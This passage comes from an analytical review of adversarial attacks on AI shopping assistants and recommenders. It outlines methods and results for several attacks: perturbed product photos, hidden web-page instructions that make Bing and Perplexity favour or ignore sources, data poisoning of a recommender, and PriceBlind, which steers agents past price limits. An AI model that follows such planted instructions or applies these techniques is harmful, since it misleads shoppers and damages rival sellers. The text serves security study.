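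Neither study measured whether a model's advice changes when it no longer recognizes a product, but sabotage probably needs less precision than promotion. To promote the cheap watch, the attacker had to make the models mistake it for something they ranked above a G-Shock, and few pictures could do that. Sabotaging the Apple Watch only required the models to mistake it for anything they ranked below the Samsung. A toy, a counterfeit, a scratched watch or an unknown brand might all have worked.

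This would also explain an apparent contradiction in the ETH results. At 4/255, the four models in Zhang and colleagues' face tests almost never named the chosen person, yet at least four of six models shifted their advice against the Apple Watch. Even if those included GPT-5.4 and Claude, which were not in the face tests, at least two of the face-test models must have shifted too. Perhaps the watch just looked cheaper to them, or less like an Apple product, and they never mistook it for candy.

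The study doesn't report how often models failed to recognise the true person at 4/255, which would be the natural test of this explanation. There are also more mundane explanations. A candy watch has a dial and a strap, so it may be an unusually close target. The researchers also picked the pair by hand, and the budget may actually have been 8/255.

Sabotaging a rival's product may not help the saboteur when the assistant has many products to choose from. If it compares ten watches and drops the Apple Watch, the sale goes to whichever watch it ranks next, which may not be the saboteur's. A test with two watches can't show this drawback.

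### The rival's own text

A saboteur who changes only the photo of a rival's product has to overcome the title, brand name and reviews on the shopping page, which still describe the real product. A seller who promotes a cheap watch can at least write a title that suits the altered photo.

One of the ETH experiments suggests that this is a serious obstacle. The researchers tried to make models identify Elon Musk as the subject of two news articles. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of each article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot, including the area with the text, worked on some models. For one article, whose title named the real subject, five of six models answered "Musk" every time. But the attack still failed when the question directed the model to the text, as in "what does this article say about the person?"

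A saboteur can't alter the whole page that a shopper's assistant sees. An assistant that reads "Apple Watch Series 11" above the picture would probably be much harder to turn against the watch than one that receives only the photo. The comparison with a news article isn't exact, though, because an article names its subject outright, while an assistant has to weigh a title against a photo to judge quality.

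### Getting at the rival's photo

In the sabotage test, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the altered Apple photo directly. A real competitor would first have to get the photo into the rival's listing or show it to the assistant some other way. There seems to be no record of a perturbed photo of a rival's product on any real marketplace.

Amazon gives sellers a limited way to try to change a rival's product photos. Sellers of the same item share one product page, which Amazon's *Get to Know the Product Detail Page* calls a "shared space". Anyone with an offer for the item can submit corrections to the title, description and images, and Amazon decides which version shoppers see.

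This is of limited use to a saboteur. Two shops that sell the same Apple Watch share its photo, so neither gains by spoiling it. A seller of a different watch has a motive, but would have to list an offer for the Apple Watch too and then get Amazon to use the altered picture.

Amazon's rules for selecting images make that difficult. According to eStore Factory's *Images from multiple selling partners to be displayed on product pages* (2024), Amazon allowed pages for "hardlines" (durable goods such as tools and electronics) to combine images from several sellers from 31 January 2024. It later gave priority to the brand owner. Each page needs at least three images: one of the product on a white background, one of it in use or in a setting, and one with information such as dimensions. Under the American version of Amazon's *Update to how product detail page images are selected*, other sellers'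 images appear only if one of these is missing. Under the British version, Amazon accepts images only from itself or from sellers with a registered brand, but also uses those images to replace sketches and low-resolution photos.

A large brand will normally have all three images. A small brand with a single photo is more exposed, although the saboteur's picture would usually appear next to the brand's own photo rather than replace it. A saboteur may also be able to go through Amazon's support staff, who can override a brand owner's content at a third party's suggestion, according to Riverbend Consulting's *How does Amazon decide who can contribute to listing details?*.

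Sellers' accounts of how these rules work in practice conflict. In a reply to the American announcement, one seller complained that somebody had changed a main image to show a bundle that never existed, and that restoring the original took a long fight. Seller_OuVrj7XbgNVLK, in *Competitor attempting to hijack listing*, accused a competitor of changing a product's images on Amazon's British site. But the seller who started the thread *Amazon Randomly Changed Main Product Picture, Will Not Change Back* couldn't get a wrong picture corrected, because support staff would accept changes only from the registered brand owner. These stories are unverified, and none involves a perturbation.

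The best-documented tampering with rivals' listings relied on bribery. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Seattle announced charges against six people for bribing at least ten Amazon employees and contractors in *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020). The indictment, *United States v. Rosenberg, et al* (2020), alleged that the group had put replacement text and images, some of them lewd, on victims' product pages to drive customers away. Gizmodo mentioned a blanket listing on which an emoji had replaced the product. Two defendants later admitted conspiring to pay bribes to attack other merchants and their listings (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Two New Yorkers plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees*). The IRS stated in *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023) that there was no evidence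 the lead defendant had attacked other sellers, though other conspirators had defaced listings.

The case shows that some sellers will pay to damage a competitor's product page. According to the prosecutors, the bribed insiders also suspended competitors' accounts and helped consultants flood the competitors' listings with fake negative reviews. Both do more damage than a perturbation, which affects only shoppers who use an assistant. But a perturbation could stay in place longer, because a competitor who checked the page would see what looks like the right photo, while anyone would notice an emoji in place of a blanket.

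### Copies outside the rival's listing

A saboteur doesn't need to alter the original listing if the assistant takes the product's picture from somewhere else. A shop that sells both its own product and a rival's is best placed to do this. For example, a supermarket with its own brand of coffee hosts photos of competing brands on its website and can edit them without breaking into anything. Merchants also choose the photos in their product feeds. OpenAI's specification, described earlier, requires them to supply an image address for each item, so a reseller of Apple Watches provides its own copy of the photo. When several merchants offer the same watch, it's unclear which copy a model would examine, if any.

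Comparison websites control the pictures of every product they review, and some earn a commission on sales. An assistant that browses the web might load an altered photo from such a site. Customers can often attach photos to reviews, so a competitor could buy the product once and upload an altered picture of it. That picture would appear alongside the official photo and other reviews, so it would probably have little influence.

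These routes might work, depending on the shop and the assistant. An attacker would need to know which images the assistant retrieves, at what size, and whether it gives more weight to the manufacturer's photo than to copies.

### Discrediting a rival with text

An attacker using text to sabotage a rival doesn't need access to the rival's page, because it can write about the rival on its own. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) calls this a preference manipulation attack, in which text on a web page leads a language model to favour the attacker's product over others. The text may be a hidden instruction or simply a claim that a competitor's website is unsafe.

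In one experiment, researchers set up web pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, for a recommendation. Without an attack, it always recommended both of two comparable cameras. After the researchers added a hidden instruction to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the promoted camera every time, so the whole difference came from recommending the other one less often, even though that camera's page hadn't changed.

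The text can be on a different page from the product it promotes. Nestaas and colleagues created several fictitious news sites and put an instruction on a separate page, telling the model to cite one of them, the *Nachmittag Post*, and ignore the rest. This worked on Bing in at most 25% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on the promoted page. It worked more often on Perplexity, another AI search engine. In 80% of the successful attempts on Bing, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the instruction, so a user would have had no reason to suspect it.

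They also wrote in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page that GitHub was the only reliable source about the lab. Bing and Perplexity then often did not cite the lab's main website, even though it was the top search result.

Traditional search engines give attackers much less opportunity to sabotage a competitor. Nestaas and colleagues know of no clear way to push a competitor down the results, apart from removing links to it. The nearest alternative is to promote the competitor with methods the search engine forbids, in the hope that the engine will penalize the competitor.

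The experiments date from 2024, and Microsoft told the researchers it was building additional protections, so the success rates may not apply to current assistants. Most of the tests also directed the search engine to the researchers' own website, where their pages faced less competition than they would in an ordinary search. Hidden text is also easier to investigate than an image perturbation, because anyone who looks at the page's code can read the instruction, which often names the product the attacker wanted the model to recommend.

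## Raising a product in a ranked list

The shopping tests by Zhang and colleagues each ended in a single choice, so an altered photo either won the recommendation or gained nothing. Many shops and assistants rank products instead, so an altered photo can help a seller without putting the product first. More shoppers will see a product that climbs from ninth place to fourth, for example. But to climb that far, it has to overtake several rivals, which may differ from one search to the next.

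### The first "visual attack"

Product photos affected rankings before VLMs were used to rank products. A recommender is a program that predicts which products a customer will like, mainly from the purchases of similar customers, and some recommenders also use the photos. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2021), Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues coined the term "visual attack" for altering a product's photo so that such a recommender ranks the product higher. They knew of only two earlier studies that attacked recommenders through images, and the attacks in both required inside access.

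In the recommenders they attacked, a public image-recognition network called ResNet turns each photo into 2,048 numbers. The recommender combines these with purchase histories and computes a score for every pair of customer and product. The attacker wants to know how the score changes with the pixels, which the chain rule splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial f} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial p}$$

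*p* is the photo, *f* the list of 2,048 numbers and *s* the score. Because ResNet is public, the attacker can compute the second part exactly. The first part lies inside the shop's own system, so the attacker has to estimate it. They upload slightly different copies of the photo, note the product's rank for each, and work out which changes in *f* best explain the changes in rank. They then alter the photo slightly in the direction that should raise the product's rank, and repeat the process.

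An exact solution would take 2,048 uploads for every step, but far fewer were enough. Using all 2,048 made the attack fail, apparently because the solution fitted the quirks of one batch of copies. The main test used 640 uploads per product.

The attacker must also see the ranking that a particular customer sees. In the main test, Cohen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the customer's purchase history and opens an account with the same purchases. They drew 100 random pairs of customer and product from each of two Amazon datasets, one with 455,412 items of clothing, shoes and jewellery and one with 224,852 electronic products. For a recommender called VBPR, the share of pairs in which the product reached the customer's top 20 was:

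| What the attacker can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 91% | 60% |
| Exact scores | 58% | 27% |
| The full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

A random item of clothing has about a 0.004% chance of being in a given customer's top 20, so even 23% is a huge increase. The 50% for electronics is odd because an attacker who saw less of the ranking did better than one who saw all of it. Still, the electronics results show that the attack can work where photos matter little. Using photos improved VBPR's accuracy by only 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing.

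Cohen and colleagues also replaced the product's photo with that of the most popular item in its category. The product rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached a top 20, so a large average gain in rank can bring a seller no benefit.

In the main test, the attacker had a large advantage over an ordinary seller, who doesn't know each customer's history. In a harder version, the attacker targeted the whole customer base with 200 invented accounts and saw only the top 1% of each ranking. The product then reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of customers. Any marketplace that logs image changes would also easily notice the uploads. The changes to the photos, of up to 20/255, began to give plain backgrounds an unnatural texture. Finally, the recommenders had no adversarial training, which uses altered photos to make a model more resistant to them.

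### Ten products in one prompt

VBPR scores each product separately, so altering one photo doesn't change the other products' scores. A VLM can instead take in all the candidates at once and write an ordered list. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked a ranking system of this kind in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or rewriting content so that AI systems recommend it. They extend the term from text to text and images together, and call their method MGEO.

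The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. It received photos of ten products, then their names and descriptions, with brands and prices, and a request such as "I am looking for a high-quality mop," and had to rank the products. Du and colleagues took the products from Amazon pages in ten categories, from baby strollers to yoga mats. The seller could alter one product's photo and add text to the end of its description, but could change nothing else.

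This attack uses no target picture. To promote a candy watch, Zhang and colleagues made its photo resemble an Apple Watch and relied on the model to prefer an Apple Watch. Du and colleagues skip this step and search directly for pixels that make the model write the list they want. Their program minimises a loss, a number that is lower the better the photo meets the attacker's aims:

$$L_{\text{image}} = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_m L_{\text{magnitude}}$$

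The first term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the wanted ranking, which puts the seller's product first. The smoothness term penalises abrupt differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels by adding up the squares of those differences. Raising two neighbours by 5 each adds nothing to this term, while raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 adds 100. The magnitude term adds up the sizes of all the changes, with a larger weight on the product than on the background, so the changes tend to fall around the mop rather than on it. A background-removal tool identifies which pixels belong to the product.

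The two λ values set the weight given to concealment relative to success. There is no fixed perturbation budget like the one Zhang and colleagues used, so a colour value can in principle change by any amount if the gain in ranking outweighs the penalty.

The loss for the text also has three parts. One rewards the desired ranking, one keeps the added text fluent and consistent with the description, and one discourages giveaway words such as "top" and "recommend". Du and colleagues took this loss from StealthRank, an earlier attack on listings without images.

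The model processes a product's photo and text together, so text tuned to the original photo may lose some of its effect once the photo changes, and the same is true of a photo tuned to the original text. The program therefore improves the text while holding the photo fixed, then improves the photo while holding the new text fixed, and repeats this for several rounds.

### How far the products climbed

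Each product in turn was the one to promote, while the other nine stayed the same. The table gives the average change in rank, where −1 means one place up. The fourth column is the sum of the second and third. The last column gives the results when ordinary AI tools (GPT-4o-mini for the text and GPT-Image-1-mini for the photo) polished the listing without any information about the ranking model.

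| Category | Text only | Photo only | Sum of the two | Both together | AI polishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby stroller | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Basketball | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Chips | −0.9 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Desk lamp | −2.2 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Juice | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −0.3 |
| Keyboard | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
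| Lipstick | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Mop | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Non-stick pan | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.6 | +0.5 |
| Yoga mat | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| **Average** | **−0.73** | **−1.30** | **−2.03** | **−2.25** | **−0.30** |

A perfect attack would score −4.5, because the average product in a list of ten starts at 5.5 and can't rise above first place. (Du and colleagues describe −4.5 as the expected result of "random promotion", but random reshuffling would average zero.) The joint attack achieved half of the possible improvement, and the photo alone achieved 29%. With the joint attack, the average product ended up a little below third place. The paper doesn't report how often a product came first, which is what counts when an assistant recommends only one.

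Du and colleagues say that the two halves of the attack reinforce each other, since their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, but the data are also compatible with no reinforcement. The difference averages only 0.22 of a place across the ten categories, with a standard error of roughly 0.4. The joint effect exceeds the sum in four categories, equals it in two and falls short in four. Excluding strollers reduces the average difference to zero, while excluding desk lamps instead raises it to about 0.5.

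Adding up ranks is a crude test. A product in second place can rise by only one place, however strong the attack, so some real reinforcement may not show up in the figures. But for desk lamps, the joint attack did worse than the text alone, which suggests that optimising the image and text in turn can also produce a poor combination.

The safer conclusion is that altering the photo helped in every category and usually helped more than adding text. The polishing result is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one round of polishing by two small models, without feedback, did little. *E-GEO* (2025), a study of product descriptions, used feedback from ranking models to improve its rewriting instructions, and the improved instructions did raise products' ranks. A seller who tests several honest rewrites might therefore gain much more than 0.3 of a place.

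### The mop that pulled up a rival

Du and colleagues print one pair of rankings in full. Before the attack, the model ranked "HoMettler Microfiber Mop Pads" ninth out of ten, on the grounds that pads "are not a complete mop". After the attack, it ranked the pads fourth and praised the way they separate clean and dirty water.

A rival, the O-Cedar H2prO Flat Mop, gained just as much, rising from sixth place to first although its listing hadn't changed. Its description also advertises separate tanks for clean and dirty water, and the model's response listed this as the reason for ranking it first. Perhaps the attack increased the weight of that feature in the model's ranking, which would have helped both products. The change might also be partly random; Du and colleagues don't report how much the ranking varies across repeated runs without an attack. With VBPR, a seller could not have accidentally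 promoted a rival in this way.

The HoMettler product seems to have started low in the ranking because its name was wrong. Its description calls it a "mop and bucket set", and at $69.99 it was the most expensive of the ten products, but a language model had shortened its Amazon title to "Mop Pads" in a preparatory step. If the wrong name did lower its rank, correcting the name might have raised it without any attack.

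### Visible photos and broken sentences

Stronger concealment weakened the attack. When Du and colleagues raised both penalties, the average gain fell from 2.25 places to 1.53. When they removed the magnitude penalty, the gain rose to 2.72, but the photos became visibly distorted. Removing both penalties gave a gain of only 2.29. They suspect that the attack became too specialised in making the answer begin with the product's name, and failed when the model opened with an introductory sentence instead.

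The changes are sometimes easy to see, even with the penalties Du and colleagues chose for the main tests. One product rose from tenth place to first only with obvious marks on its photo. They count this as a failure because a human moderator would notice the marks. They don't say how many photos looked like this, and the average of −2.25 appears to include them. They also didn't test whether shoppers can spot the changes.

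The text has a similar problem. One description the attack produced includes "Step the perfect blend of innovation, playfulness the Spalding Rookie Gear Basketball!" This might go unnoticed on a large marketplace, because many listings there contain clumsy English. But it is less fluent than the paper's abstract suggests, and a seller with a reputation to protect would probably not publish it.

### What a real seller would not know

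The seller in these tests had white-box access to the ranking model, which no marketplace gives its sellers. Du and colleagues suggest that a real attacker would use a similar public model as a surrogate, but they didn't try this, and all of their results come from one small model from early 2025. The ETH attack transferred to commercial assistants, but it changed what a photo resembled, whereas MGEO optimises one model's exact answer. MGEO is closer to the perturbation described earlier that made web agents carry out a chosen action. That perturbation lost most of its effect on less closely related models, so it is doubtful that MGEO would transfer.

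Du and colleagues also measured success with the same nine rivals and the same request that the program had used to optimise the photo. A real shopper might ask for a cheap mop instead of a high-quality one, or the search might return different rivals. A photo tuned to one list may be much less effective on another, but the paper does not test this. The prompt also contained no star ratings or reviews, which would give the model other grounds for ranking a rival higher.

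In a long catalogue, a search would first pick the candidates, and MGEO does not help a product that the search leaves out. The 2021 attack was more ambitious in this respect because it moved products up from among hundreds of thousands.

A later abstract of *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* focuses more on how VLMs use knowledge from text and images. It gives no new figures and mentions no transfer tests. It links to public code, whereas according to the January paper, the researchers released no "attack-ready code intended for misuse".

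### Poisoning the recommender's training

Du and colleagues left the ranking model unchanged. An attacker can also try to change the model by slipping altered material into its training data, a method called data poisoning. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *VENOMREC* to VIP5, a recommender that learns from customers' purchase histories and from product images and text.

The attacker controls a few customer accounts. In the main tests these are 0.1% of the total, or about 39 of the 39,387 accounts in the clothing dataset. The attacker doesn't know the recommender's weights but does know which public encoders it builds on. The attacker first averages the embeddings of best-sellers in the promoted product's category to find the region where popular products lie. The attacker then slightly alters the pictures and reviews that the accounts contribute for the promoted product, so that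 image and text together move towards that region. Last, the attacker adds the product to the accounts' purchase histories and waits for the developer to retrain the recommender.

Guan and colleagues chose products from the least popular 20%. Without an attack, these products never appeared in the test customers' top 20. After the poisoned training, the promoted product appeared in the top 20 for 72% of customers in clothing, 58% in sports goods and 87% in toys. It reached the top five much less often, for 12% of customers in clothing. The attack works best for a single product. When it promoted five at once, the top-20 rate for clothing fell to 13%.

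Much of this effect doesn't come from pictures. Guan and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time on the clothing data:

| What the attacker changed | Customers with the product in their top 20 |
|---|---|
| Purchase histories only | 27% |
| Histories and images | 42% |
| Histories, images and text, each altered separately | 56% |
| The same, with images and text coordinated | 72% |

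The last step is better evidence than the MGEO results that image and text can reinforce each other, because both versions alter the same things and differ only in coordination. But the full attack's advantage over simpler attacks depends on the recommender. With a larger version of VIP5 and the toy data, inserting the product at random points in the fake histories put it in the top 20 for 95% of customers, compared with 96% for the full attack.

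VIP5 worked from CLIP embeddings computed in advance, and the attack as described alters those embeddings for selected parts of a picture. A real customer can upload only a picture, and would have to find pixels that produce the altered embeddings.

An altered listing photo can take effect the next time a model ranks the product, and the effect ends when the marketplace removes the photo. Poisoning requires fake customers and has no effect until the developer retrains the recommender. The effect then persists even if the fake reviews are deleted, until the recommender is trained again without them. Poisoning can leave the seller's own listing untouched, so an inspection of its photo would find nothing. But it affects only systems trained on the shop's customer data.

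## Agents that buy the wrong item or ignore a price limit

A purchasing agent is harder to attack than an assistant that compares two uploaded photos. In a screenshot of a shopping page, the altered photo is only one small picture among several. The agent also has to click on one particular spot, so making the product seem slightly better may not change where it clicks.

### The first attacks on web agents

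*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) started this line of research. Its 200 tasks run on VisualWebArena, a set of working test websites that includes a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. In each task, a user gives the agent a goal, and somebody else on the site, such as a seller, wants a different outcome. For example, the seller might want the agent to put a certain item in the cart or report the wrong colour or price. In the image attacks, the seller could change each colour value by up to 16/256 in a single photo that covered less than 5% of the page.

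The most successful attack targeted the captioner, a small model that many agents at the time used to write a caption for each photo. The agents passed these captions to the main model along with the screenshot. Because the captioner's weights were public, an attacker could compute a photo that made it write a chosen sentence. With GPT-4o as the main model, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's message, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 31% of tasks, compared with 67% with the older GPT-4V. This attack is closer to a prompt injection than to the Rolex attack, because the photo is only a way to get the attacker's text to the main model.

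Without a public captioner, Wu and colleagues had to rely on transfer. They computed the change on four CLIP encoders, moving the photo's embedding towards a description they wanted and away from one they didn't. This succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o first captioned each photo itself, but in only 10% when it worked from the screenshot alone. A simulated test points to two reasons for the low figure:

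| Size of photo / size of screenshot (pixels) | No text about the product | Text describes the real product |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

A description of the real product cut the attack's success rate by more than half for the smaller photo, and by less for the larger one. A seller's altered photo is therefore less likely to work on a page of search results, where small photos appear with titles under them, than in a phone app that shows one large photo at a time.

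Some agents have a second model that reviews their work. In the captioner attack, a reviewer that received clean captions lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25%. A reviewer that received the same false captions as the agent raised it to 36%, because it sometimes rejected correct actions and recommended the ones the attacker wanted.

### A shop with a $7,400 sweatshirt

For *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small web shop and an agent that could buy items in it. The agent is given a command such as "buy a sweater". It takes a screenshot, sends it to a vision-language model (VLM), gets back an action such as a click on the first item, and carries it out. It repeats these steps until it has bought something or used up its attempts.

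The experiment compared two open models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 630 trials for each combination of model and attack and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Two attacks, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, use the shopping model's own gradient. The basic iterative method starts from the original photo, while projected gradient descent in this experiment starts from a randomly disturbed copy. The third attack uses four public CLIP encoders to push the photo's embedding as far as possible from its starting point.

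| Model and attack | Correct purchases | Reported success | Drop from clean baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no attack | 90.2% | – | – |
| LLaVA, basic iterative method | 47.4% | 52.6% | 42.8 |
| LLaVA, projected gradient descent | 46.2% | 53.8% | 44.0 |
| LLaVA, CLIP encoders | 33.1% | 66.9% | 57.1 |
| Qwen, no attack | 98.3% | – | – |
| Qwen, basic iterative method | 93.5% | 6.5% | 4.8 |
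| Qwen, projected gradient descent | 92.3% | 7.7% | 6.0 |
| Qwen, CLIP encoders | 84.5% | 15.5% | 13.8 |

The paper defines success as the purchase of the attacker's product, yet every success rate it reports equals 100% minus the share of correct purchases. This counts ordinary mistakes as successes, and LLaVA fails to make the correct purchase 9.8% of the time even without an attack. The last column, which I calculated from the paper's figures, removes these mistakes. The attacks on LLaVA still look strong, while those on Qwen look weaker, though with 630 trials even a 4.8-point drop in correct purchases is too large to be chance.

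A wrong purchase may also be useless to the attacker. The CLIP attack has no target and only makes the photo's embedding less like the original's. If the altered photo shows the sweater the shopper wants, the agent may fail to recognise it as a sweater and buy something else, as a saboteur would hope. If the photo shows some other product, making it harder to recognise gives the agent no obvious reason to buy that product. The paper doesn't make clear which of these products' photos was altered in most trials. The failures presumably also include trials in which the agent bought nothing.

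The target of the two gradient attacks is also unclear. The main text describes the answer in their formula as the correct one, but the appendix describes it as the action the attacker wants. The appendix is probably right, because the formula as printed in the main text would make the model more likely to answer correctly.

The appendix shows two purchases in a shop with three products: a sweatshirt at $7,400, a pair of pants and a golf bag. Only the sweatshirt's photo was altered. With the command "buy sweater", the agent clicked on the sweatshirt. This was the only sweater on the page, so an agent that saw the unaltered photo should have bought it too, but the paper counts the purchase as a success for the attack. With the command "buy pants", the agent clicked on the golf bag and explained that "product 2 matches because it is a pair of pants", which didn't benefit the sweatshirt's seller.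 LLaVA also buys the wrong item in about one in ten trials with unaltered photos, so without a second run on the unaltered page we can't tell whether the attack contributed to this mistake.

For the CLIP attack, the gap between the models has a simpler explanation than the differences in architecture that Paredes La Torre infers from it. LLaVA-v1.5 uses a CLIP encoder that is one of the four on which the attack computed its changes. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, so only the 15.5% measures transfer to an unfamiliar one.

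I would be careful about calling Qwen robust as well. The two attacks that used Qwen's weights did worse than the one that didn't, even though an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, and more. This suggests that the two were poor attacks. In the tests by Zini and colleagues described earlier, a white-box attack with a slightly lower budget almost always ruined a smaller Qwen2.5-VL's description of a photo. Ruining the description of a full-size photo is easier than redirecting a click on a web page, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

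### When the shopper asks for the cheapest

The command "buy a sweater" leaves the agent some choice. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, by Jiachen Qian and Zhaolu Kang, uses a command with one right answer: buy the cheapest item. The screenshot shows two products, one for $10 to $50 and one for $200 to $2,000. The seller of the expensive product alters its photo, with a budget of 8/255, so that the agent clicks on it anyway. The attack is called PriceBlind, and it minimises a loss with two terms:

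$$L = L_{\text{click}} + \lambda L_{\text{cheap}}$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to output the screen coordinates of the expensive product. It resembles the ranking attack by Du and colleagues, which also searched for pixels that make a model write a particular answer. In many cases this isn't enough, according to Qian and Kang, because the agent still reads the price. The second term is meant to deal with that:

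$$L_{\text{cheap}} = 1 - \cos(e, c) + \beta \cos(e, e_0)$$

Here *e* is the embedding of the altered photo, *e*₀ is that of the original, and *c* is the average embedding of 500 photos of goods under $20, such as pens, plastic containers and cleaning supplies. With several surrogate models, the attack adds up this term over their encoders. Suppose β is 1 and the original photo of a coffee machine has a similarity of 0.5 to the cheap goods. Its similarity to itself is 1, so the term is 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. An altered photo with a similarity of 0.8 to the cheap goods and 0.6 to the original has a lower score, 1 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8, which is better for the attacker. The coffee machine still looks the same to a person, but the photo's embedding is closer to the average for cheap goods.

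Zhang and colleagues did the reverse when they altered a photo of a cheap watch so that an AI model would treat it as more like a Rolex. A seller can't do both with one photo, so they must guess whether shoppers will ask their agents for the best product or the cheapest.

Qian and Kang tested the attack on 200 simulated pages modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. The table gives the share of pages on which the model chose the expensive product. Mobile-Agent-v2 is an agent that operates phone apps from screenshots:

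| Change to the page | Mobile-Agent-v2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Random noise | 7% | – | – | – |
| "Best Deal" label | 32% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Pop-up window | 45% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| PriceBlind | 82% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

A second phone agent, AppAgent, chose the expensive product on 79% of the pages. The attack was white-box because the two agents ran on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, the same models used to compute the altered photos.

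The row for random noise adds a comparison that the watch tests lacked. Noise of the same size raised the share only from 4% to 7%, so graininess alone doesn't explain the result.

With two products on the page, an agent that clicked at random would choose the expensive one half the time. The two white-box results are well above that rate, but the closed-model results are below it and could in principle come from confusion instead of steering. That seems unlikely for GPT-4o, which would have had to guess on about four pages out of five even though both prices were still legible.

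In this test, each closed model received one screenshot and one instruction and answered with click coordinates, rather than working as an agent. A real purchase goes through a product page and a cart, where the agent sees the price again. The models were also old when the paper appeared in April 2026. They included versions of GPT-4o and Claude from May and June 2024.

The wording of the request matters too. In a supplementary test, the attack succeeded in about 68% of cases when the shopper asked for an item "strictly under $50", 91% for a "budget-friendly option", and 95% for "the best deal ASAP". Qian and Kang warn against comparing these figures with their main results. The order makes sense because the agent can check a price against an exact limit, but judging the "best deal" depends on an impression of value, which the attack distorts.

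Another supplementary test varied what the agent received. The attack succeeded 82% of the time when the agent saw only the screenshot, 52% when it also received the page's text and structure, and 13% when it received no screenshot. The 13% is strange because an agent that never sees the photo can't react to its pixels, so the rate should be close to the 4% that the phone agent scored without an attack. With 200 pages, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The paper itself says not to read much into the result for text-only agents, and that result makes me trust the other two numbers less. It is still plausible that page text helps agents resist the attack, since it states the price in a form that the altered photo can't affect. The paper's most effective defence also relies on a separate check of the price.

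### Knowing where the product will appear

The attacker needs the coordinates of the wanted click to compute the first term of the loss, so they must know the layout of the page. A real merchant doesn't choose the product's position, the neighbouring products or the size of the shopper's screen. If the seller prepares a photo for a page that shows the coffee machine on the left, but the shop puts it on the right, the photo pushes the agent to click on the left, where a rival's product now is.

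Qian and Kang acknowledge that the attacker they describe, who has the screenshot or knows a stable page template, is stronger than a merchant who just uploads a photo.

A merchant who knows the agent's image encoder but not the page layout could still use the second term of the loss, the cheap-goods term, which depends only on the photo, the encoder and the pictures of cheap goods. On Mobile-Agent-v2, this term alone led to the expensive purchase on 39% of pages, compared with 45% for the click term alone and 82% for both together. As a rough estimate of that merchant's success rate, 39% is therefore probably better than 82%. The paper doesn't say how well the cheap-goods term works alone on closed models, where it would presumably do worse.

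### Do pictures outweigh prices?

Qian and Kang call the failure "visual dominance hallucination". In their account, the model reads the price correctly, but the altered photo makes such a strong impression that the price no longer decides the matter. They support this with measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input against each other as it writes each word. In Qwen-VL, the average share of attention was:

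| Part of the input | Unaltered photo | Altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Price text | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Everything else | 0.40 | 0.31 |

These numbers fit the explanation but don't prove it, as the paper acknowledges. The attack changed the photo to produce a particular click, and a model about to click on a product may well direct more attention to its picture. The shift in attention could therefore accompany the wrong choice without causing it. The paper reports no test that would separate the two possibilities, such as leaving the altered photo in place, forcing the model's attention back to the price text, and checking whether the agent returns to the cheap product.

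The shares of attention add up to 1, so when the picture's share rises, the rest must fall in total. The paper's simple model of the effect changes only the picture's part of the calculation, so the price text and everything else should shrink by the same factor, from 0.28 to about 0.17 and from 0.40 to about 0.25. The price text fell further, to 0.11, and the rest fell less, to 0.31. The comparison is rough because these are averages over many steps, but it suggests that, besides the picture becoming more prominent, something reduced attention to the price in particular.

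The agents' explanations don't all fit either. Qian and Kang sorted the reasoning that agents gave in successful attacks into three patterns. In 45% of cases the agent mentioned the high price but still called the product good value, which is what their account predicts. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attached the neighbouring product's price to the expensive item. An agent that believes the coffee machine costs $30 has weighed the price properly but has the wrong price. The paper notes that a model's explanations are weak evidence of how it made its choices. Still, these explanations hint at more than one kind of failure.

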